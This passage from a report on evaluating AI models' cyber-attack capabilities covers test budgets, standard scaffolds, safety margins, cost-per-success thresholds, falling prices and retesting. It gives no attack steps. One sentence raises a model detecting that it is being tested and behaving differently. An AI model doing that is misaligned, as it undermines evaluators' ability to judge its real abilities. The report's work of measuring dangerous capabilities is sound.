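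The two scores in this example are hypothetical, and real results may not rise so smoothly. AISI found that no model could finish its 32-step simulated network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have recorded no completed attacks.

### A standard scaffold

One way to make scores comparable is to test every model in the same scaffold. *Claw-Eval* (2026) does this on general agent tasks, with no adjustments for individual models. It avoids commercial scaffolds because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce.

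A standard scaffold makes comparisons fairer, but it may not get the best performance from every model. Small models are especially likely to do worse than they could if the scaffold was designed for larger ones. In one of the experiments described earlier, adding a map of the code helped a small model but made a mid-range one do much worse.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains how to check whether a test is strong enough. The evaluator first runs the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose the test detects the ability 95% of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has the ability, a negative result lowers that chance to about 5%. If the test detects the ability only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance only to about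 41%, which is little reassurance.

This method depends on having a suitable reference model. A scaffold that works well with a large reference model may fail with a small one of the same ability. A result that raises no concern is also weaker evidence if the new model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Better scaffolds keep appearing, so somebody has to update the standard one and retest the older models.

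### A safety margin

Evaluators can also require safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level, in case the system later improves. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommends testing with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to agree on the threshold before the test and to include tasks slightly easier than the critical level, so that they can see when a model is approaching it.

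To choose a margin, a developer has to forecast how much other people's scaffolds will improve. Companies explain little about how they make these forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 25% for its account of how later enhancements affect its assessments. It asks for details of the enhancements the company tested and the forecasts behind its margin.

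A margin also can't make up for a test budget that is far too small. In the example above, success rose by 25 percentage points between 2 million and 50 million tokens. Another model could rise from zero to 20% over the same range. A company that tested this model with 2 million tokens would see no successes, so it would get no warning even with a threshold of 1%.

### A curve of success against budget

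AISI recommends testing at many budgets and publishing the whole curve. It is developing "minimum informative budgets" to tell when a budget is large enough. AISI checks whether the hardest tasks a model can solve keep getting harder as the budget grows.

A large developer could afford this. One curve would cost around $3,500, assuming 70 tasks, five attempts at each and AISI's average of about $10 per attempt. Harder tasks and larger budgets would raise the cost.

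A curve cannot be used to decide whether a danger threshold has been crossed until someone chooses the point on it that represents a realistic attacker. It also applies to a single scaffold, so it may level off because the scaffold is poor. A curve for one long attempt may look very different from a curve for many short ones, so evaluators interested in weak models with verifiers should publish both.

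### A limit on cost per success

Irregular's measure, cost per success, could also be used to set a threshold. A policy might require safeguards once a system can build a certain kind of exploit for less than $1,000. This would make it possible to compare a cheap model that usually fails with an expensive one that usually succeeds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also favour economic measures, because criminals who want money are likely to adopt tools that reduce their costs.

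The evaluator has to decide which costs to include. If an attacker spends $5,000 on improving a system and then $50 on each success, one success costs $5,050, but a hundred cost an average of $100 each. Whether the system is above or below the $1,000 limit therefore depends on how many targets the evaluator assumes.

The measure is also undefined if the evaluator sees no successes, which is common with weak models on hard tasks. It is least suitable for assessing state-backed groups, which may pay far more than $1,000 for access to an important target.

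### Falling prices and retesting

A dollar limit can become outdated quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold per year. At that rate, an exploit that costs $10,000 today would fall below a $1,000 limit within 11 months.

This calculation assumes that the price of exploits falls as fast as the prices Epoch AI measured and that the trend continues for another year. Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but not hacking. It also found that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold per year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. After one year, $10,000 would fall to about $130 at the faster rate and $2,100 at the slower one. *The Price of Progress* (2025)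 cites estimates that also vary, with yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of posted prices, finds much slower declines. After adjusting for quality, the price of AI fell by about half in a year, which would turn $10,000 into $4,800. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use more tokens. Epoch AI's approach probably fits attackers better, since it is based on the cheapest way to get a given result, which attackers are free to use. But Zhu's results are a good reason not to assume that attacks will get cheaper as fast as tokens do.

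The fall in prices that Epoch AI measured comes partly from people switching to newer models. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell by only about 10% a year. A company that keeps retesting the same model may therefore see little change while the cheapest available attack becomes much cheaper. To detect this, someone has to repeat the test with whichever model and scaffold are currently cheapest for the job. No single developer is well placed to do so, because the cheapest system may combine one company's model with another's scaffold.

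*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, describes a developer that used to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for both training computation and better training methods. The developer now publishes risk reports every three to six months, but it did not mention in its announcement that it had dropped the earlier trigger. A regular schedule is better than a compute trigger at catching improvements in scaffolds, which don't change a model's training. At Epoch AI's rate, costs would fall by a factor of about 1.9 in three months and 3.6 in six.

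Retesting is most useful when the developer can act on the result. If a new scaffold makes an open-weight model dangerous a year after release, a developer who retests it can warn defenders but can't take the model away from attackers. For open-weight models, a large safety margin before release is therefore more important than frequent tests afterwards.

### Tasks with and without a reliable check

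Some security tasks allow many attempts and a mechanical check, while others allow neither. A single test budget can't be realistic for both.

With a verifier, a model with a modest score could still succeed after many attempts. Evaluators could set a lower threshold for such tasks, but it would be simpler to keep the same threshold for harm and change how they measure success. The damage from a break-in doesn't depend on how the attacker checked the exploit beforehand. Evaluators could count repeated attempts when a reliable check exists and the target can be reset, and only first attempts on live systems. When a model looks for flaws by reading code, evaluators would also need to report how many of its findings are wrong, because an attacker or defender has to sort through them.

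Some companies already have separate thresholds that roughly follow this division, though they don't explicitly give verifiers as the reason. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta has one threshold for breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish and another for finding and reliably exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software. The two conditions in OpenAI's Critical threshold are similar. An attacker can do most of the work of building an exploit on a private copy of the software, but has to do much of a network break-in on the real target.

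Many attacks involve both kinds of work, and the stage without a good check can limit the whole operation. The weak model from the earlier calculation has an 87% chance of building an exploit in a hundred attempts with a perfect verifier. If it then has a 10% chance of getting through the network without being caught, its overall chance of success is under 9%. Doubling the number of exploit attempts would raise that only to just under 10%.

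Which tasks have verifiers can also change. A team that writes down what each customer of a web shop is allowed to see creates a check for a flaw that previously had none, and an attacker who builds an accurate copy of a network can practise on it. A policy that relied on a fixed list of tasks without verifiers would miss such changes, so evaluators would have to review which checks an attacker could realistically use every time they retest.
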